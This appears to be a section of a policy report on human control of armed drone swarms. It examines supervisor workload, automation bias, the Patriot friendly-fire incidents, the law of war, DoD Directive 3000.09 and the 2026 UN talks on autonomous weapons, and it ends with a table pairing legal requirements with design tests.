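Suppose a swarm proposes 50 attacks in 60 seconds to one supervisor. If she looks at all of them, she has 1.2 seconds for each. If a proper look takes six seconds, she can review only ten. Suppose also that two of the 50 targets are civilian vehicles, which she would recognise if she looked properly. The approval rule determines what happens to the 40 attacks she doesn't review.

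| Rule | What happens to targets she has not reviewed | Lawful targets attacked, on average | Civilian vehicles attacked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves each attack | The drones leave them alone | 9.6 | 0 |
| She approves groups of ten, after checking two from each | The drones attack them unless she rejects the group | 44.5 | 1.5 |
| She vetoes exceptions | The drones attack them | 48 | 1.6 |

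Approving targets in groups is almost as dangerous here as the veto. It works better when a person can judge the whole group in one look, as with ten howitzers parked in a fenced compound, but badly for ten vehicles scattered across a town that share only the software's label.

Requiring approval for each attack protects the civilians only if the supervisor lets the other 40 proposals lapse. If her commander expects an answer to all 50, she may press "approve" every 1.2 seconds. Requiring her approval would then have the same result as giving her a veto that she never used.

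### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on one person directing many robots comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

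Two people took turns commanding the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. Both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. They chose tasks such as surveying a building, and software usually picked the vehicles and planned their routes. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

On 16 November, one commander had 91 physical robots and later 30 simulated ones. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift, though they were not necessarily all moving at once. At least 12 of the 103 must have been simulated. The largest shift, with 140 physical robots in the launch area, had two commanders.

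Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from sensor readings of signs such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, counted as overload, but they were clustered. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when the commander was launching as many vehicles as possible in front of important visitors, 16% of estimates counted as overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload came the next day, during communications failures, and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for an armed swarm to carry out many attacks.

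These estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.

The exercise also included a real recall. At 13:31 on 17 November, the commander started a mission in strong winds, and some older quadcopters began falling almost immediately. The display was not receiving updates from the vehicles, and the commander could not issue new orders until it did. Colleagues asked for a recall, but the commander did not start ordering the quadcopters home until 13:37. On another occasion, the display was at least half a minute out of date, and a commander said, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 450 metres in half a minute.

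The exercise's objective measures covered workload but not mistakes, though one commander called selecting individual vehicles "not only tedious, but error prone". The software sometimes assigned physical drones when the commander wanted simulated ones, and a wrong selection could have endangered the safety crew.

Nobody made a lethal decision, because printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots "neutralised" hostile tags by Bluetooth. Once a camera had read a tag, a look-up table supplied its meaning, so the commander never had to judge whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a civilian. Live video might help with that judgement, but the team had found it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and bandwidth was limited. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the workload. Although OFFSET is good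 evidence that one trained person can send about a hundred robots around a town, it is therefore very weak evidence that the same person could judge a hundred attacks.

Laboratory studies also suggest that workload rises when something goes wrong. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 18 volunteers, operators were under more strain when a swarm's task failed and they had to step in again than when tasks ran without help.

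Sudden changes in the number of drones can also be hard to handle. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Accuracy hardly changed when the number of drones rose by two from one clip to the next, but it fell when the number rose by eight. Some participants said they felt panicked. The task was artificial, and software could flag a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a supervisor who suddenly took over a colleague's drones might have similar trouble.

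### Trusting software too much or too little

Even with enough time, a supervisor may approve a bad attack because the software recommended it. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. It can lead a supervisor to act on wrong advice, which is the bigger danger when she has to approve attacks, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded, which is the bigger danger when she can only veto them.

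In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation. A robot then disagreed with some of their answers, and participants reversed their identifications even though the disagreement was random.

Training may help people supervise a swarm. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, but they were completing a survey for a small course bonus, with no lives at stake.

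Earlier research had similar findings. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many of the experiments that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing something close to their real work showed weaker bias or none.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites some studies where it increased reliance and others where it reduced it. Relying on software less isn't always safer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

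Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more such errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a recognition model is right 999 times in 1,000, a supervisor who approves everything will nearly always look competent.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Some Patriot air-defence crews trusted their software too much even in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

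The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts only 11 engagements by American units. Two of these, or 18%, involved friendly aircraft.

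According to the Board, Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. If the software mistook, for example, one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four friendly aircraft would appear as missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that fired at all of them would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

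Hawley blames decisions that the Army and its engineers made years before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews practised routines more than judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. As engineers automated more of the system, the crew's job changed from operating it to supervising it, but training and procedures did not change to match.

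Automation was one of several causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and Patriot batteries had weak links to other air-defence units. A crew that doubted its software might have had little other information to judge by.

Patriot has both automatic and semi-automatic modes, Hawley explains in an essay for CNAS (2017), an American think tank. An Army briefing after the shootings recommended operating it manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Board also wanted operators to have more control. But changing the mode helps only if the crew can recognise a bad recommendation. Hawley says that soldiers who uncritically accept the system's recommendations are not supervising it effectively. Ten years after the shootings, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found that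 training still did not prepare Patriot operators for complex engagements.

### Approval in name only

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy objects a week from drone and camera footage, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. The article warns that exhausted staff may end up "rubber-stamping" recommendations they can't properly re-evaluate.

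If the week's 12,000 objects appeared at an even rate, there would be one every 50 seconds. That would be too many for one analyst working day and night, but ten analysts on duty together would have more than eight minutes for each object. The rate is unlikely to be even, though. If a tenth of the objects appeared during one hour of an assault, the same ten analysts would have 30 seconds for each.

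The volume is therefore good evidence that approval could become a formality, but not that it already has. The shortage of people makes this worry more plausible. According to the article, one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and front-line units were at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength.

The article also says rubber-stamping has happened in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues are more sceptical of early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets from a system called Lavender. They think Israel's use of it reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was setting those levels, well before anyone reviewed a particular target.

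Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the Army Research Laboratory, write that pressing a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding why, isn't an acceptable level of human control. Approval without understanding can also provide someone to blame. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation has defined who is responsible for what.

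An army could look for rubber-stamping by recording how long its staff spend on each target and how often they reject one. A rejection rate near zero might mean the software is excellent or that staff aren't checking properly. Planting false targets in exercises would help distinguish the two.

### When could more autonomy be safer?

The Cipher Brief article also argues that requiring human approval can lead to deaths. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Suppose the 50 proposals in the earlier illustration were interceptions of attack drones heading for a city. If the supervisor approved only the ten she had time to review, the other 40 drones would get through, and the approval rule that protected civilians on the road would put the city's residents in danger.

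Autonomy may also be safer than a rushed operator in some attacks on the ground. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical busy pilot who receives a list of targets from a drone and overlooks an airliner that the software has wrongly labelled a threat. An operator who expects to lose the link may also approve an attack before the situation is clear. It might be safer to let the drone continue without a link under a narrow, recent authorisation, and attack only if it confirms the target and detects nobody nearby.

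The case for autonomy is strongest when nearly everything in the area is hostile, as in closed airspace during a drone raid. A road near a village is likely to carry many vehicles that aren't hostile, just as the airspace Patriot crews faced in Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Octopus is therefore a good argument for autonomous air defence, but a weak one for autonomous attacks on vehicles.

An attacking force, unlike an air-defence crew, can also often slow down. If the swarm proposed no more than six attacks a minute, the supervisor would have ten seconds for each, and all 50 would take a little over eight minutes. Some howitzers would probably escape in that time, but she could review every target.

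Adding supervisors would also give each of them more time, though they would have to coordinate. When the two OFFSET commanders worked together, they split the town between them. One said this lowered the workload. The other felt it raised the workload, because they had to talk more and it was sometimes unclear whose orders had caused an event near the boundary between their areas.

### What the supervisor needs to see

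The OFFSET commanders could see each other's orders only after they were issued. In an armed swarm, a supervisor who sees a drone turn towards a village needs to know immediately whether a colleague ordered the turn, the software chose it, or something else caused it. The table uses invented details to show what a display might contain.

| What the supervisor needs to know | Illustration |
|---|---|
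| The current engagement mode | Attack tracked howitzers in the woodland, with human approval for each |
| Who set it, and when it ends | Two named officers at 13:50, expiring at 14:30 |
| What happens next | Drone 7 will attack howitzer 3 |
| Which drones have not acknowledged a stop | Stop sent to 12 drones and confirmed by 10, with drones 4 and 9 silent |
| How long remains to intervene | 20 seconds for drone 7 |

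The last figure should be the time left to send a stop command that can still work, which is shorter than the time to impact. Suppose drone 7 last reported eight seconds ago, when it was 40 seconds from impact. If a stop command takes four seconds to arrive and the drone needs another eight to turn away safely, the supervisor has 20 seconds left (40 − 8 − 4 − 8).

The display should also show each silent drone's last known position, its lost-link behaviour and the time when its permission expires. The supervisor could then warn people near drones 4 and 9.

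OFFSET's display already did some of this. It showed each vehicle's current task and whether its data were up to date, and it let the commander end a task from a list. Sounds drew attention to important events.

The order of the list matters too. If the display put the software's most confident identifications first, the supervisor would spend her minute on the targets least likely to be mistakes. Putting the doubtful ones first would usually be better. In the earlier illustration, she would catch both civilian vehicles if they were among the ten most doubtful targets, even with only a veto. She could still miss an excavator that the software labelled a howitzer with high confidence.

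Some researchers want software to take over tasks when an operator is overloaded. Longo describes work on swarms that adjust their autonomy to the operator's mental state. This could be useful for navigation but would be dangerous for attacks. If a rise in the operator's heart rate switched a swarm from needing human approval to attacking unless a human vetoed it, the swarm would gain wider permission to attack without anyone ordering the change. When the operator is overloaded, the swarm should propose fewer attacks or hold its fire, unless its approvers have already agreed to a defensive mode for that situation.

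## What do law and policy require of the control architecture?

No treaty specifies how many people must approve a change to a swarm's engagement mode, or how soon a stop command must reach the last drone. The law of war regulates attacks with any weapon and mostly leaves the engineering to armies. The most detailed public engineering rules are in an American policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself and was ordered to update in 2026. In November 2026, states at the United Nations agreed to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

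### Meaningful human control

Article 36, the disarmament group that Richard Moyes leads, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into this debate in 2013, when it asked the British government to require such control over individual attacks. The group wanted to exclude machines using force with no human control. It included the word "meaningful" to also exclude cases where a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why.

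In 2016 Moyes listed what such control needs. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user must have accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and its surroundings. Somebody must be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable afterwards. The supervisor in the earlier illustration had 1.2 seconds for each of 50 targets, so she would not have had time to judge them even if she had approved every attack.

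The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, in the circumstances it actually meets.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understood what it could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible.

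Neither condition requires a person to be watching at the moment of attack. Suppose a bus pulls up beside a howitzer. The passengers are a strong reason not to attack, so a drone that detects the bus and turns away meets the tracking condition, even with no link to its operator. A drone under live supervision fails the tracking condition if the supervisor is too rushed to notice the bus. The tracing condition is not met if the captain approved a target-scoring formula that nobody had explained to her, and the formula's engineers never expected anyone to use it near a road.

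An army can't measure moral understanding directly, but it can test parts of it. It could stage hundreds of scenes with civilians near a target and count how often the drones turn away. It could also ask a captain to predict what the swarm will do in each scene, then compare the predictions with what the swarm does.

The harder problem for a swarm is deciding whose reasons the drones must respond to. Drones that obeyed a thief perfectly would be responding to his reasons, and investigators might trace the attack to him. Meaningful control therefore has to mean control by people with the authority to use the weapon, which makes credentials and signatures part of meaningful control. Even if the general had that authority, his attack on a crowd would fail the tracking condition, because the drones would not respond to the fact that the people there are civilians.

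### Judgment, control and command

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that "appropriate" has to be flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. It also argued that a weapon should above all carry out its commander's intentions, and that more manual control doesn't always help it do so.

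Judgment and control differ most clearly after launch. A commander who fires a missile at a radar site has exercised judgment but has no control over the missile in flight. If judgment is enough, an approval she signed at 13:50 could justify an attack at 14:25 by a drone that nobody can contact. Those who insist on control would want somebody to be able to affect the attack between approval and attack, or at least limits so tight that nobody should need to.

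Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, offered a position between these in a 2023 paper on "meaningful human command". She starts from the advance care directive, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would write a similar directive for the weapons, deliberating carefully before the attack. This suits attacks that are too fast for a person to follow, or so long that nobody could stay alert. The howitzer authorisation in the earlier illustration is a simple directive of this kind.

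The comparison with medicine also shows a weakness. Unlike a doctor, who can interpret a patient's instructions in a situation the patient didn't foresee, a drone that detects a white flag hanging from a howitzer can't work out what the commander would have wanted.

### The duty to call off an attack

The most important binding rule for an override is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

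Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to cancel part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The ICRC's version of the duty requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

Artillery is considered lawful even though crews can't recall a shell after firing it. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated its understanding that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel it.

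That reading is sensible for shells, but it creates a bad incentive for drones. If a drone has no radio, nobody has a practical way to cancel its attack, and if nobody is watching, no reason to cancel it will become apparent. An army could therefore seem to escape the duty by building drones that can't receive orders.

The rest of Article 57 closes much of this gap because it also requires precautions in choosing the weapon. A commander who has both a recallable drone and a silent one would need a good reason to use the silent one beside a village. If she does use it, she has to limit the area and time before launch so that the situation is unlikely to change, because she can't intervene afterwards.

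How long a permission to strike can reasonably last without a link depends on who could arrive. Suppose an operator's last view shows nobody within a kilometre of a howitzer, and the warhead endangers people within 200 metres. Somebody walking at 5 kilometres an hour would need almost ten minutes to enter the danger zone, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour would need less than one. A five-minute permission would be reasonable in roadless woodland and reckless beside a busy road, unless the drone could reliably detect the car on its own. This is an inference from Article 57, which contains no such numbers.

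The British reading refers to authority as well as practical possibility, so giving more people the power to stop an attack also gives more people the legal duty to stop it. If only the general may stop the swarm, only he clearly has that duty. A sergeant who also holds a stop credential has a duty to use it if she sees families near the target.

The Protocol forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. A commander who gave broad authorisation to attack "military vehicles" anywhere in a town might come close to breaking this rule, depending on whether a person or system assessed the danger to civilians around each vehicle.

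Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. For a swarm, that review should cover every engagement mode an operator could select.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public version of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sorts weapons into two main categories and requires more scrutiny for one, but it doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack.

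A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank doesn't. The swarm is therefore acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if the captain approves attacks on three howitzers she has seen on her screen, and as an autonomous one if she approves attacks on any tracked howitzer in the woodland.

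A swarm that can switch into an autonomous mode needs the stricter review, however rarely anyone uses that mode. Three senior officials must approve the swarm before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. A later version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions or intended targets differ substantially from those approved. A minor update to the target-recognition model might not need new approval, but an update that added trucks to the target list probably would.

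The defensive weapons exempt from the senior review include supervised weapons that protect deployed drones by attacking objects, not people. An interceptor that guards a swarm could therefore be exempt even though the swarm itself needs the review.

A weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area must end it or get more input from the operator. A drone without a link to the operator can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

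Losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. A drone that loses contact at 14:05 and attacks a howitzer inside the woodland at 14:25 has stayed within its limits, even if the commander tried to recall it at 14:06. Operators of a "supervised" autonomous weapon must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but not every autonomous weapon has to be supervised. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, come closer to a general requirement because they call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

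Several other requirements apply to the controls themselves:

- Operators must be able to see clearly what they have to do and what the system will do.
- The system must give feedback on its status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The hardware and software must have suitable protection against tampering and cyberattack.
- Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and the data it uses.

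The testing rules suit engagement modes well. They treat a system as having "operating states" and a "state transition matrix", which describes how it can move from one state to another. Every new or revised state needs further testing, and a change to the transitions may require a new operational test of the whole system. Testers who followed these rules carefully would examine how a swarm moves from weapons hold to weapons tight as well as how it behaves in each. They could also test the slow recovery of permission that Oktenli recommends.

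The directive does not set how many people must approve a wider engagement mode during a mission. Its review by three officials works like a two-person rule for the weapon's design, but an army could satisfy it and still let one captain release the whole swarm.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense first issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012. A later revision strengthened some parts and made others less explicit.

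| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Outsiders | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on a drone must not select new targets by itself | No explicit rule |
| Urgent waiver of the senior review | Could not remove that review's legal check | No such exception, but a separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains |

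The new wording on outsiders in the 2023 text is broader because it covers interference that stops short of taking control, such as jamming a drone or feeding it a false position. Most of the publicly known incidents in Ukraine were of this kind, so the 2023 text fits the evidence better. Under that text, officials should also monitor whether changes in the design or the battlefield have made a weapon less able to resist interference.

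The drawback is that the revision no longer names the worst outcome, an enemy choosing a drone's targets. Preventing that requires different defences from preventing jamming, and a manufacturer could put most of its effort into jamming and still claim to have dealt with interference. The directive arguably still covers hijacked attacks, because its definition of failure includes unintended attacks that result from cyberattacks, false signals and tampering in the supply chain. However, a separate requirement to prevent hijacking would be easier to test.

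Neither version deals well with misuse by someone inside the chain of command. The 2023 directive defines an unintended engagement as force against targets that "commanders or operators" did not intend, so the definition doesn't cover a captain who is an authorised operator and attacks a village on purpose. The law of war and her rules of engagement forbid the attack, but the directive's security rules are mostly about outsiders.

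The loss of the explicit rule on lost links probably matters less than it seems, because a drone that selects new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs the senior review under the 2023 text. But the old rule is worth restoring, because it gave engineers a plain instruction that they could test in an afternoon by switching off a transmitter.

The revision also changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow software to supervise software.

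### The American rules may be about to change

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but unpublished. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems where a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

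The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Both accounts could be accurate, since the official described current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. Doctrine also doesn't decide which weapons the armed forces may buy. Under the 2023 directive, a swarm that needs approval for each attack would have to go through the senior review before it could be given a mode that needs only monitoring, so any change to the directive would matter more than the change in doctrine.

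In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That period ended in early September.

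No replacement for the 2023 directive appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update. The provisions most worth comparing between the old directive and a new one are the review of weapons that can switch modes, the limits on time and area, and the wording on interference, because weakening any of these would affect swarms more than a new slogan about human judgment would.

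The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems quickly, and doesn't mention control. The milestones she reports don't include a new directive.

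### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists will acquire them. None is legally binding, but this one addresses the misuse of a swarm more directly than most of what followed.

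On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a longer set of "elements of an instrument". Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, described them the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said they include a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, specify how people exercise that control, and require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

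The strength of the control requirement is open to dispute. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft by the same group, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved that clause in one revision from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move might suggest a new duty, but Turkey holds, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

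Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the affirmation that human control and judgment are necessary, but calls the talks' report "significantly watered down". The final text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it.

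For a swarm, the cut to "design and development" is probably the most damaging. An army can't add an independent gate or separate signing keys just before an attack, so a rule that covers only use takes effect after the important choices have been made. The loss of explainability is harder to understand from an American point of view, because the Pentagon's directive already requires technology that relevant staff can audit and explain. Human Rights Watch doesn't specify which state asked for which cut.

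The experts also agreed that a lethal autonomous weapon is a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target and cause loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari, in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network the combination may change from one attack to the next. One drone may find the target, a second confirm it and a third strike it. An unarmed sensor could count as part of a weapon simply because it can contribute, and might then need the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires.

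A broad definition could bring a relay drone or a supplier's recognition model into the review, which is useful because an intruder might well attack the swarm through one of these. The word "capable" might also cover a swarm that its operators keep on weapons hold but could switch to weapons free. But the definition would exclude a swarm that cannot attack without human approval, as Kallenborn's category of mass-destruction swarms does. A pact based on this definition would therefore cover only part of the danger from misused credentials.

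### An instrument by 2028, binding or not

The expert group left the next step to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a compromise of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The compromise still called the result a "draft protocol", which would have made it a treaty text.

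On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly committee resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Under the consensus rule, however, a single state could block it.

Early on 21 November the conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. The members settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

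The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. A swarm might include drones from several allies, so differing rules on who may release them would be a practical problem as well as a legal one.

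The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the move to binding rules. The United States and Russia hold that existing law is sufficient. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes.

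Existing law already forbids the worst attacks in this report, including those on the village and the crowd, but its requirements are not detailed enough for another country to check. "Human control, in a form we choose" could mean a person who approves each target, or an officer who pressed a start button six hours earlier. A treaty with limits on time, area and target type would narrow that range, but it would be hard to verify, because an army could change a swarm's engagement mode in seconds once the inspectors left.

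Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as states did with landmines in 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty, and a new one without them would leave out two of the countries working hardest on these weapons.

### From requirements to tests

The second column of the table gives the legal force of each requirement, where "binding" means binding on parties to Additional Protocol I. The design features and tests in every row are inferences, since neither the law nor the directive prescribes them.

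| Requirement | Status | Design feature | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel or suspend an attack when the target proves not to be military, or the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Binding, and customary law according to the ICRC | A stop command that each drone acknowledges, with permission that expires soon after the link fails | Move a dummy bus beside the target after launch, jam part of the swarm, and count the drones that still attack |
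| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Binding | Recent sensor evidence and enough time for a person to review it | Mix excavators with howitzers and record the errors of the software and the supervisor |
| Review the legality of a new weapon | Binding | A complete list of engagement modes and of who can change them | Compare the settings on fielded drones with those the lawyers reviewed |
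| Finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask the operator | US policy | A timer and boundary in an independent gate | Feed the mission software a false clock and a false position |
| Resist interference by unauthorised parties | US policy | Signature checks on every drone, with approvers' keys in protected hardware | Give testers control of the mission software but not the keys, and have them attempt a release |
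| Show the system's status and let operators deactivate functions | US policy | A display of the current mode, who set it and the time left to intervene | Measure how long trained operators take to stop the right drone at full workload |
| Test new operating states | US policy | A record of every mode and every permitted change between modes | Try each change under jamming, including the recovery of permission |
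| Ensure control and human judgment | Agreed by the UN experts, not binding | Narrow authorisations that name the person responsible | Ask commanders to predict what the swarm will do, then compare |
| Select no new targets after losing the link | Explicit US policy for semi-autonomous weapons in 2012, now an inference | A lost-link setting that can only narrow permission | Cut the link at each stage of an attack |
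| Require two people to widen the engagement mode | Inference | Two signatures that each drone checks for itself | Attempt a release with one valid key, then with the same key used twice |
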